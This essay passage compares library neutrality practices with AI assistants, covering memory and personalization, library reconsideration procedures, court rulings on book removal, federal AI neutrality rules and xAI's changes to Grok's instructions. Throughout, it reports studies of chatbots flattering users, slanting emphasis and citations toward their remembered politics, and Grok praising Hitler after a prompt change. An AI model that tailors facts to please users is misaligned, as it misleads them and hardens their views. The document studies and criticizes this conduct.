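Laws that require false statements are worse. Since 2022, Russia has punished what it considers false information about its armed forces with up to 15 years in prison. An assistant operating there might have to avoid describing the killings of civilians in Bucha, a town near Kyiv that Russian troops occupied that spring. It could decline and tell the user that Russian law prevents it from answering. It could also truthfully report that the Russian government denies responsibility. But it can't write that the killings never happened, even with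 a notice beneath the statement, because the statement would still be false and many people wouldn't read the notice.

If a government insists on the falsehood, or forbids the company to mention that anything is missing, the company has to choose between misleading its users and leaving the country. It should leave, as a librarian should resign rather than tell patrons that a massacre was a hoax. But users would lose more from the company's departure than patrons would from the librarian's resignation. Most users never asked about Bucha, yet they would lose the assistant that explained their blood tests and helped with their taxes.

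## Personalization and echo chambers

An assistant can adapt its answers to a user's country, and it can also personalize them based on what it knows or infers about the person asking. Librarians have personalized their service for generations, mostly when recommending novels, and they have fairly strict habits for doing so.

### How librarians recommend books

Librarians call this work readers' advisory. When a patron wants a book recommendation, the librarian asks her to describe a book she enjoyed and listens for what she liked about it. A patron who praises *Wolf Hall* for its Tudor politics might want a history of the period, while one who loved being inside Thomas Cromwell's head may prefer a novel that gets as close to a different character. Joyce Saricks and Nancy Brown, who wrote a standard American handbook on the method in 1989, told librarians to listen for pace and characterization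 as well as subject.

The librarian bases her suggestions on tastes the patron has just described, and doesn't guess from a political badge on his coat that he would enjoy a senator's memoir. The patron can also ignore her suggestions and browse. Books for and against gun control are shelved together under the same Dewey number, so a patron looking for one will see the other.

Readers' advisory can still narrow what people read. If a patron wants more books like the last one by his favourite conservative radio host, a good librarian will find them without pressing a liberal rebuttal on him. But the patron knows what he asked for, and he can see the other books on the shelf.

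Librarians also try to limit the records they keep about patrons. People who fear for their privacy "lose the freedom to explore ideas", according to ALA, which urges libraries to avoid creating unnecessary records and to dispose of borrowing records they no longer need. ALA also says libraries should give the government records that name patrons only under a legal order, and should resist the order until a court has seen good cause. Since 2011 it has asked libraries with self-service pickup shelves to hide who reserved which book. When the FBI demanded computer records from a consortium of Connecticut libraries in 2005, four librarians fought the demand in court, and the FBI dropped it the next year.

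When a library doesn't keep borrowing records, its librarians can't remind a patron which detective novels he has already read. Some libraries therefore let patrons choose to keep a reading history.

### What an assistant remembers

ChatGPT condenses earlier conversations and draws on them in later ones, even when the user never asked it to remember anything, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a report by researchers at Princeton University. Columbia Journalism Review cites a study of 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, and 28% contained personal data as defined by European privacy law. A librarian who kept similar notes on her patrons would break ALA's rules, even if her recommendations were helpful.

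An assistant can also infer a user's ideology without being told it. In *AI Pandering* (2026), AI-driven "users" with different political personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The personas never stated their ideology, but both chatbots adjusted how far they agreed, which news sources they recommended and how confident they sounded about identical facts. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view. The effect was strongest with extreme personas, and invented users are probably more consistent than real ones, so these rates may be too high for ordinary conversations.

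Inferences can also be wrong. A churchgoing hunter from rural Texas may be a Democrat. A patron whom a librarian misjudges can see the odd choice of books and say so, but a user who gets an answer written for a Republican has no other answer to compare it with.

### Purpose, politics and flattery

Suppose a soybean farmer in Iowa asks how tariffs have affected the country. An assistant that remembers her job can include what happened to soybean exports. If she has been teaching herself economics, it can use the terms she knows, and if she has said she cares most about food prices, it can begin with those. The assistant is fitting its answer to her purpose, her level and her stated values, which a librarian would learn in a reference interview.

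Suppose the assistant remembers that she admires President Trump. It starts with the revenue the tariffs have raised and mentions higher prices only at the end. A neighbour who votes Democratic asks the same question and gets the prices first and the revenue last. Both answers may be accurate, but the assistant has fitted its emphasis to each woman's politics, which neither asked it to do. Both wanted to know how tariffs affect the country, and that doesn't depend on how they vote.

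Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to sacrifice accuracy in order to agree with or flatter its user. If the farmer writes that foreign exporters pay the whole tariff, a sycophantic assistant agrees, although most studies have found that American importers and their customers bear most of the cost. The assistant can do this without any memory of her, because her question contains her opinion. The slanted answer about revenue is a different fault, since the farmer had expressed no opinion and the assistant said nothing false.

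Researchers use "sycophancy" more loosely. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that studies have applied it to agreement with false claims, support for people's existing politics and failure to question how someone frames a problem. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates deference to an opinion from deference to an identity. When a model is given only a label such as "Republican", it has to infer the user's opinion from a stereotype about Republicans before it can shift towards that opinion. The farmer's slanted answer is closer to this deference to identity.

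*PersistBench* (2026) defines "memory-induced sycophancy" in a way that an assistant's makers could use as a rule. It occurs when a question calls for a neutral, factual answer, independent of who is asking, and a stored belief or trait inappropriately pulls the answer towards the user's views. Whether a memory is relevant therefore depends on the question. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a remembered preference may help with a recommendation but be irrelevant to a question of fact. In an example from *OP-Bench* (2026), an engineer at an electric car company asks whether everyone should switch to electric cars at once, since they produce no emissions "in all cases". His job is a good reason to give him more technical detail about batteries and power stations, but not to agree with him.

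Memory can also make ordinary sycophancy worse. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three memory systems with five families of models, using conversations in which users voiced plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morals. Sycophancy rates were up to 40% higher than when the models were given the conversation itself. The main cause seems to be the way these systems summarize. A user might say that antibiotics cure colds and then accept a correction, but the system stores only that she believes antibiotics cure colds. Three simple changes to the memory systems substantially reduced the problem without making the systems worse at recalling facts.

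### The Princeton audit

The Princeton researchers used people's own accounts to detect personalization. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, in the last days before the midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this information with ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their accounts and recorded the replies.

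The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration's record, local election news and voting advice, such as which Texas Senate candidate would suit a voter worried mainly about living costs. The extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated all four answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which ones used memory.

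The repetition matters because ChatGPT rarely words an answer the same way twice, and some of the difference between two answers is chance. The researchers therefore subtracted it:

memory effect = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers with the same setting

For example, if answers with the same setting typically differed by 0.5 points and answers with different settings by 0.6, the effect of memory would be 0.1 points. The Algorithms+Elections Project found an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The effect was largest for questions about news.

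This figure shows that memory changes the slant of answers, but doesn't show the direction. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, and this held for both Democrats and Republicans.

A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is small, and no reader would notice it in a single answer. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an answer with memory would lean further towards the user's side than a randomly chosen answer without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. Which company's model someone uses probably matters much more, since different companies' models have scored far apart in other tests. But a shift towards the user's own party doesn't cancel out over many questions the way chance variation does. Nobody has yet measured whether it adds up to a change in what people believe.

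An average can also hide large changes for a few people. In one of the two published examples, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote. The answer scored 0 without memory, but with memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. In the other, the answer given to a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it.

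The Ohio answer became more balanced as it moved towards the user's party. The researchers write in their summary that personalized responses "contain more partisan slant", but their figures measure how far answers moved, not how far from the middle they ended up. If ChatGPT's ordinary answers lean left, as several tests have found, memory may make answers more balanced for Republicans and less balanced for Democrats. That would be an odd way to achieve balance, because the result would depend on each user's history.

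The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory was on in both cases, but with two cases this would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. A week earlier, McQue (2026) had reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were recommending candidates. Both findings can be true, since the Princeton team tested only ChatGPT and used its own wording.

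The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize, as in the farmer's case. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes two minor differences: answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. Emphasis can matter even when every fact is right. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people read accurate summaries of little-known historical events that differed only in framing, tone and emphasis, and the summaries influenced their political opinions.

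These results are preliminary. The researchers published early because of the election and warned that the numbers may change. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy repeated the figures and the warning when it reposted the report on 18 November. The sample was small, and people who let researchers install software in their browsers may not be typical. AI judges can misread slant, although a consistent bias would affect all four answers equally. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison may miss some personalization.

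### One remembered sentence

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on the sources that models cite. He gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the midterms and the same ten search results for each question. Nine results came from publishers across the political spectrum, and the tenth advanced a false claim or conspiracy theory. Just before the question, he inserted either one short memory about the user or none.

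He scored the political balance of the first three articles cited:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ articles cited, up to three

| What the memory told the model | Average change compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| The user likes to read a named publisher | That publisher appeared in the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often |
| The user is a Republican | Balance moved right by 0.125 |
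| The user is a Democrat | Balance moved left by 0.035, which could be chance |
| The user distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the election's integrity | Balance moved right by 0.123; the false article appeared 6.3 points more often |
| The user is a college professor, or a real estate broker | No significant change |
| The user keeps a houseplant | No detectable change |

The shift for Republicans is equivalent to replacing a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. All six models leaned left without any memory, which may be why the Democratic label shifted them less. It is reassuring that the models did not act on occupational stereotypes, even though professors are mostly Democrats and real estate brokers are more often Republicans.

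The false articles are more worrying. The OpenAI models never cited them. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 24% of its answers without a memory and in 54% with a memory that the user distrusted the media. Hagar notes that citing an article is not endorsing it. Someone with a theory about election fraud might well benefit from an answer that names the false claim and refutes it, and the citation counts don't show how often the answers did this.

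Hagar found large changes in sources, but the Princeton audit found almost none. The memories Hagar used were blunt and placed right next to the question, whereas a real account holds many memories unrelated to politics. His experiment shows how models can respond to an explicit label, but the Princeton audit is a better guide to what ChatGPT users get.

A memory about a favourite publisher is the closest of these to readers' advisory, because the user has stated a taste. But a user who likes reading a magazine may not want the assistant to rely on it for facts about an election.

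### Whether agreement hardens opinions

A person is in an echo chamber when she mostly meets views she already holds, and opposing views are missing or discredited. A chatbot that agrees with everything she says might create one, but a tenth of a point of slant doesn't.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. According to Tech Policy Press, participants first rated their position on an issue such as gun control and how sure they were of it, then talked with a chatbot the researchers assigned them. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views, while conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People also enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and tended to choose them.

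The researchers found that people enjoyed talking to an agreeable chatbot because it validated them, for example by praising their reasoning, but that their views hardened because it gave them one-sided facts. A company that removed the compliments but kept the same selection of facts would therefore make its assistant less pleasant without stopping it from hardening users' views.

An assistant can mislead a user with true facts if it selects them to please her. Suppose she is 60% sure that a policy works, which is odds of 3 to 2. The assistant gives her three accurate findings in the policy's favour, each of which should double her odds. They rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. Three equally strong findings against the policy would have brought her back to 60%. She reasoned correctly at every step, but the assistant had chosen the findings to please her. United Nations University describes a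 mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief when talking with an agreeable chatbot. The model shows that such spirals are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

Users may not notice a slant that matches their own views. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and those that disagreed highly biased. Testing even-handedness by asking users whether the answers they received were fair would therefore miss a personalized slant.

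These chatbots were instructed to agree, so the results don't show what an ordinary assistant does. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, included an unmodified model. The study had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and compared the unmodified model with ones that offered confirming or disconfirming examples. The unmodified model hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as one designed to agree. The puzzle had no political stakes, but looking only for confirming examples is the same mistake in politics.

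The evidence about personal quarrels is better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. It is reasonable to guess that the same holds for an argument about immigration, but the study did not test this.

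### Narrower searches

Concern about AI echo chambers predates memory features. In 2023, Lazovich's *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* found that ChatGPT-3.5 gave different answers when told a user's political party. People can also build an echo chamber through the questions they ask. A 2024 paper by Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao, the source of the phrase "generative echo chamber", found that people asked more one-sided questions when using conversational AI search than when using an ordinary search engine. A chatbot that shared their opinion made this worse. Companies have long since replaced the models used in both studies, but people may well still ask leading questions.

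An experiment suggests that chat can narrow what people explore, at least outside politics. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (October 2026), people looked for live events either by chat or by traditional search. The chat users explored fewer of the three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre) and made more requests for things the catalogue didn't contain. The researchers think this happens because people base their questions on what they already believe is available, and the system reflects those beliefs back. A library shelf corrects for this a little, because patrons see books they would never have thought to ask for. An assistant could do the same by mentioning a related question the user hasn't asked.

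### When chatbots change minds

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later.

This was also personalization, because the model answered the evidence that each person had offered, which a general fact sheet cannot do. Someone who believes a 9/11 conspiracy theory because jet fuel can't melt steel needs to hear that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. The model adapted its explanation to each person's argument without changing the facts to please them.

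Agreement does not always divide people, either. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that took on a party identity and a position. Conversations reduced polarization when the chatbot broke the pattern people expected, either by disagreeing with a participant from its own party or by agreeing with one from the opposing party. Hvylya reports a Financial Times analysis which found that the major chatbots nudge people towards moderate views, with Grok pulling towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left.

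These results fit with the experiments on sycophancy if the effect depends on which facts a chatbot selects. A chatbot tends to weaken a false belief when it presents the evidence against it, and strengthens a belief when it presents only the evidence for it. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model which to do. A company makes the same choice less visibly when it trains a model to please users and then lets it remember what they think.

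### Remedies

Cheng and colleagues tried two easy fixes, giving the chatbot a more neutral, machine-like style and telling people that the reply came from an AI. According to The Decoder, neither seemed to protect people's judgment of their own conflicts.

A company could turn off an assistant's memory for political questions. The Princeton audit suggests that this would remove a small average slant and a few large ones. But the assistant would have to recognize political questions, and it would also lose useful information. A voter who has already mentioned using a wheelchair and living in Ohio shouldn't have to repeat this to find an accessible polling place.

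Withholding particular memories would be better. Hagar divides a memory system into four stages: storing records, retrieving some for a question, wording them and delivering them to the model. At the retrieval stage, a company could withhold a user's party or her opinion of the media but let through her state and reading level. This is safer than telling a model to ignore what it has just read. She may still reveal her politics within a few sentences of the current conversation, though, and MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) warns that long conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's views.

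Another remedy is to show what the assistant remembered:

> For this answer I had two notes about you: you vote in Ohio, and you like short replies. You can change or delete either one. I didn't use any notes about your politics.

The system should generate this notice from its record of which memories it retrieved, because a model's own account of what influenced it may be wrong. Even an accurate notice can't show the user how a memory changed the answer, and knowing about a bias doesn't reliably protect people from it. But the user can correct a bad guess, and can ask again without the memory and compare the answers. ALA's advice to tell patrons how a library uses their information supports giving at least this notice.

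Andrew Hall, who helped run the public survey of model slant, would go further and let users choose. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he proposes that an assistant give a neutral answer first and then offer versions from openly political viewpoints. It could also show two viewpoints side by side, or have users pick one in advance. Hall admits that each option has a drawback, since people may ignore the offer, tire of reading two answers, or forget which viewpoint they picked and settle into an echo chamber. His research with Westwood and Grimmer gives some support to the neutral default, because Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers best. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes assistants, and from a16z crypto, an investment firm.

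The remaining remedy, and the oldest, is to mention the strongest case against the user's view. Many people would find this paternalistic. An adult who asks for arguments for lower immigration knows that other people disagree, and she may have heard their arguments for years. Adding a rebuttal she didn't want treats her as Asheim's censor treats readers. It may also fail, because people thought the disagreeable chatbots were biased, and users could switch to a more agreeable competitor.

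The objection is convincing when the user has chosen a side. If she asks for a speech supporting lower immigration, the assistant should write it and need only add a brief offer to help her prepare for rebuttals, as long as it makes the same offer to someone writing for the other side. The objection is much weaker when she asks an open question such as "Should we admit fewer immigrants?" She hasn't asked for one side, so the opposing case is part of the answer. An assistant that omits it because of something she wrote in an earlier conversation is being paternalistic, because it decides for her which arguments she would like to hear.

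Sarah Cen, a co-author of a large study of AI answers about the 2024 election, suggested to Fortune (2025) that an assistant start with a fairly generic answer and adjust it as the conversation continues. This is slower than giving a perfectly tailored reply at once, but it resembles a reference interview, and the user can see each adjustment because she asked for it. If she tells the assistant to stop giving her the other side of a contested question, it should do so, as a librarian would. It should still tell her that vaccines don't cause autism if she later asks whether they do.

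## Who sets the policy and who can challenge it

A user can tell an assistant to leave out the other side's arguments, but she has no say in the policy behind its answers. A library patron has a little more power, because she can read her library's policy, find out who approved it and file a complaint under it.

The American Library Association (ALA) wants every library's collection policy to include a procedure for reviewing books that people object to. A governing board, usually made up of elected or appointed local people, approves the policy, and trained staff apply it to particular books. When everyone respects this division, the board leaves decisions about individual books to the staff.

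### One complaint about a book

Suppose a woman's public library has a book that argues for much lower immigration. She thinks the book is racist, is sure one of its crime figures is wrong, and wants the library to remove it.

Under the New Jersey State Library's *Model Request for Removal/Reconsideration of Library Material Form and Procedures* (2025), a patron who objects to a book first talks to a librarian or senior staff member, then to the director. If neither satisfies her, she fills in a form. Other patrons can still borrow the book until a review committee decides.

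On the American Library Association's *Sample Reconsideration or Statement of Concern Form*, a patron who objects to a book has to state whether she examined all of it, what concerns her and what she thinks it does well. The last question makes her look for reasons to keep the book, as Asheim's selector would. She can also suggest other books that provide additional information or viewpoints, so the library might buy a reply to the book instead of removing it. The library promises her a written result within 30 days.

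Staff then prepare a file. According to the American Library Association's *Formal Requests for Reconsideration* (updated 2026), the file should include a summary, the selection criteria the book meets, its awards, positive reviews, how often patrons borrowed it and how many nearby libraries own it. ALA doesn't ask for negative reviews, which tilts the file towards keeping the book.

The committee can correct for this, because the American Library Association's *Guidelines for Reconsideration Committees* asks members to read the entire book and the available professional reviews. They should set aside their personal beliefs and compare the book with the library's written criteria. The woman's dislike of the book's viewpoint is not a reason to remove it, but accuracy is a legitimate criterion, so the committee should check the crime figure. One wrong number in 300 pages probably wouldn't justify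 removal, but if the whole argument depended on invented numbers, the committee would have a good case for it.

The committee meets in private, which protects its members from pressure but hides their discussion from the woman. Its report to the governing body therefore has to give the minority's reasons as well as the majority's. She should get a personal letter explaining the decision, and ALA rules out a form letter.

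She may then be able to appeal. The American Library Association's *Statement of Policy* recommends allowing appeals from people who want a book removed and from those who want it kept, and says no single employee should be able to remove a book. Libraries differ on the details. Under Arlington Library's *Request for Reconsideration Appeal*, she has ten days to appeal to the library director and two randomly chosen advisory board members, whose decision is final. Under SSPL's *Guidelines and procedures for reconsideration of library materials*, a committee of professional librarians hears the appeal. These librarians know more about choosing books than most board members do, but they are reviewing their own colleagues' decisions.

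Under ALA's sample wording for public libraries, patrons may also request reconsideration when they object that a book is missing from the collection.

### Who has the last word in court

These procedures constrain librarians more than they constrain the politicians who oversee them. In 1976 the school board in Island Trees, on Long Island, ordered a group of books removed from its libraries after some members got a list of objectionable titles at a conservative group's conference. The board then appointed four parents and four staff members to review the books, but it rejected most of their advice and removed nine, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*. Steven Pico, a student, and several others sued.

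In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), the Supreme Court did not settle whether public schools may remove library books for their ideas. As The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iowa Law Barring Books with "Descriptions or Visual Depictions"* (2026) explains, four justices objected to such removals, one short of a majority. Four others thought a government may choose what its own schools offer, and Justice White saw no need to decide the question yet. The ALA's guidance for school libraries cites *Pico* as establishing that students have a right to receive information, but no majority of the justices agreed on that.

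In a newer case, seven patrons of the public library in Llano County, Texas, sued in 2022 over the removal of 17 books, including a sex-education book, two books about racism in the United States and several picture books about flatulence. County officials generally testified that the library had routinely weeded the books as outdated, damaged or seldom borrowed. The trial judge did not believe them. He found that their main motive was to prevent access to particular views, and ordered the county to return the books.

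In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), the full Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed the trial judge by ten votes to seven. The ten judges held that patrons have no constitutional right to receive information from a library, so they can't use such a right to challenge what it buys, keeps or removes. One reason they gave was that nobody in the case could agree on a test for an improper removal. The patrons had argued that a library may not remove even a racist book because of its views.

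Seven of the ten judges went further and called a library's choice of books the government's own speech. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Seven Fifth Circuit Judges on Public Library Selection and Curation Decisions* (2025), this part is not binding precedent because only seven judges joined it. In their view, a county's message is only that "These books are worth reading", not that it agrees with every book it owns. This is compatible with ALA's position that lending a book doesn't imply agreement with it.

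The judges' best evidence came from librarians. A Texas state manual tells libraries to weed books with biased or racist views and outdated ideas about gender roles, and an ALA handbook treats discarding the withdrawn Dr. Seuss titles as basic maintenance. The judges saw little difference between this and the 19th-century libraries that kept out novels to protect readers' morals. This is fair evidence that librarians sometimes judge viewpoints, but it doesn't follow that a county may remove a book for any reason. In dissent, Judge Stephen Higginson objected that under either argument, the public can't challenge a removal, whatever the motive.

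The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 December 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Little v. Llano County*). The ruling remains in force in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, though the Court's refusal does not mean that the justices agreed with it.

Courts elsewhere have since reached different conclusions. In April 2026 the Eighth Circuit lifted the orders blocking an Iowa law that bans books with descriptions of a sex act from school libraries. The judges treated a school library as part of the curriculum, which a state may restrict for legitimate teaching reasons, and said *Pico* had decided nothing about the First Amendment. The American Association of School Librarians called the ruling "deeply concerning" in *AASL Issues Statement on Injunction of Senate File 496* (2026). In Colorado, by contrast, a school district dropped its appeal in January against a federal judge's order to restore 19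 books, according to Publishers Weekly's *Defendants in Crookshanks v. Elizabeth School District Abandon Appeal* (2026).

Florida has taken the government-speech argument furthest. Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is 'Government Speech,' Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026) reports that at a hearing in April 2026, judges asked whether a state could fill its school libraries with only Republican authors, and the state answered that it could. The case was still undecided in late August, according to Jensen's *The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions* (2026). In another ruling in October, the same appeals court required Florida school board members to testify about why they had removed particular books. Law360's *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says* reports that board members can keep their reasons for adopting a policy private, but not their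 reasons for applying it to a particular book. Such testimony helps with Asheim's problem of checking motives, since a judge can compare what officials say under oath with what they did.

### Federal policy on neutrality

The federal government has also taken positions on neutrality in both libraries and AI. In January 2025 the Education Department's civil rights office dismissed complaints about schools removing books. The American Library Association's *Book bans are real* (2025) replied that students could not get books they needed and that school librarians had lost their jobs for defending the freedom to read.

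The Department of Education also hosts *Reviving Library Neutrality in an Age of Activism*, a blog post critical of library degree programmes (last reviewed on 5 December 2025). Caleb May, who wrote it, is a past president of the Association of Library Professionals, which he helped found as an alternative to ALA. The post is his opinion and has no legal force. May wants librarians to treat complaints in good faith and to choose books by "the standards and sensibilities of the communities we serve". He warns that a profession that sees every complaint as censorship will lose its funding.

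The advice about good faith is sensible, and New Jersey's procedure supports it by starting with a conversation. Following a community's sensibilities is harder to reconcile with neutrality, because a library that did so would favour the local majority. In its own guidance, ALA asks libraries to collect material that represents both majority and minority beliefs.

The Trump administration has used its power as a customer to influence AI. An executive order of July 2025 bars federal agencies from buying language models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into guidance that December. Models must be truthful, acknowledge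 uncertainty and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, according to Government Executive (2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause. The March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to comply with the neutrality rules, but the June version requires them to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA took comments until 3 August, when the clause was still a proposal, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

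Most of the principles would suit a library. But the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological bias and names no conservative equivalent, which is odd in a rule about neutrality. GSA removed the reference from its June draft, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause* (2026), so the clause is more even-handed than the order. ALA has a similar difficulty with Article 9.

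A contractor also can't really ensure that a model is neutral when two tests of ChatGPT in the same summer gave such different results. Officials would have a lot of room to decide which contractor had failed, and many political questions are about those officials' own actions. A company that wants to keep a contract may hesitate to let its model give answers critical of them. The rules cover only what agencies buy, but a company might find it cheaper to give the public the same version.

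Ordinary users have no comparable power over a company. The seven judges in *Llano* relied partly on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treats a private website's selection of other people's posts as the website's own speech. Courts haven't settled how far that reasoning covers a chatbot's answers. Where it does, the First Amendment would protect an AI company from government orders about those answers without giving users any right to challenge the answers themselves.

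### How Grok's instructions changed

A company can change its assistant's answers much faster than a library can change its collection. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X. Like other assistants, Grok follows a system prompt, which staff can rewrite in minutes without retraining the model.

In February 2025 users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had not asked for approval. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company again blamed an unauthorized change, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from altering them without review.

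Other changes that year were official. In early July xAI added a line to Grok's instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. The company deleted the line and later apologized for the posts, which it blamed on a separate set of instructions that had been active for about 16 hours.

The clearest sign of Musk's own influence came that week. A user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. By the next day Grok was naming low birth rates, a concern Musk often raises. *The New York Times* tested successive versions of Grok's instructions and found that the July changes had moved answers to the right on more than half of its political questions, though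 some answers on social issues had moved left.

Someone has to decide how an assistant should answer, and Musk may sincerely have thought the first answer was wrong. But he made the complaint and ruled on it himself, without citing a published rule that the answer had broken. ALA's policy against removals by a single person is meant to prevent this.

Publishing the prompts helped because outsiders could see what had changed and test the effect, but it didn't reveal everything. That month Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza, although its published prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI then added an instruction to stop this.

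### Comparing the safeguards

A library's main protections against bias have AI counterparts of very different strength.

| Safeguard | Library | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | A board approves the policy | The company publishes a document and can rewrite it alone |
| Professional independence | Staff follow a code that their employer didn't write | The company trains the model and employs the people who write its rules |
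| Appeal | A written decision, often followed by an appeal | A feedback button, usually with no decision |
| Outside review | Governing bodies, voters and some courts | Journalists, researchers and large customers |
| Alternatives | Other libraries and bookshops | Other assistants, search engines and libraries |

Libraries and AI companies are most alike in having written criteria. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents are more detailed about contested questions than most collection policies, and anyone can compare an assistant's answer with them. But a library board usually has to adopt changes at a public meeting, where patrons can object before the board decides.

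The comparison between librarians and AI assistants is weakest on professional independence. A librarian whose director orders her to break the policy can cite ALA's Code and ask ALA for confidential help, although she may still lose her job. An assistant has nothing outside the company to appeal to. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic, but the company decides how to train that willingness and could remove it through further training. Independence would have to come from the employees who write the rules, and they have no professional association that has a code like ALA's.

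Outside reviewers of AI are active but have little authority. The Washington Post or Forum AI can publish an embarrassing result, but a company can ignore it. Federal agencies would have more power as customers. GSA's draft clause would require contractors to give the agency at least 30 days' notice of planned material changes. The administration's guidance also calls for letting users give feedback, according to GovWhitePapers' *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Notice of major changes would be useful to the public too, since users currently may not know when an assistant has changed.

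AI users seem best off in their access to alternatives. The Fifth Circuit's majority reasoned that a patron who can't find a book in the library can order it online or borrow it from a friend. Switching assistants is easier than either, but it helps only users who suspect that something is missing, and another assistant with similar leanings may leave out the same thing.

### A complaint about an answer

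Suppose a user asks how immigration affects wages, and the reply omits studies that found losses among workers who did not finish high school. If she suspects political bias, she can press a thumbs-down button and add a comment, but she will probably never learn whether anyone agreed with her.

A proper review would have to begin by establishing what the assistant does. A library committee can read the same book as the person who complained, while an assistant may write something different each time. The company would need to save the answer, with her permission, along with the model version, the system prompt and any memories or search results it used. Reviewers could then repeat the question. If the assistant makes the same omission in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is:

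1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an omission occurs in 5% of answers, 20 attempts would reveal it about 64% of the time and 60 attempts about 95%. Reviewers should also count how often the assistant leaves out studies that found no losses. If it omits both kinds equally often, the answers are too short or too vague, but they aren't biased in the way she suspects.

The reviewers would judge the answers against the company's published document and, like a library committee, consider accuracy separately from viewpoint. A library keeps a book on the shelf during a review, but a company should correct a wrong drug dose at once. If the complaint is about balance, the company should not change the assistant until the reviewers decide, because otherwise people could change the assistant's politics just by complaining.

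Correcting an assistant is harder than withdrawing a book, because the company would have to change the instructions, the search tool or the training, and any of these changes could alter answers that nobody complained about. The company should first test the change on related questions, including some from the other side of the dispute. Grok's week in July shows what can happen without such testing.

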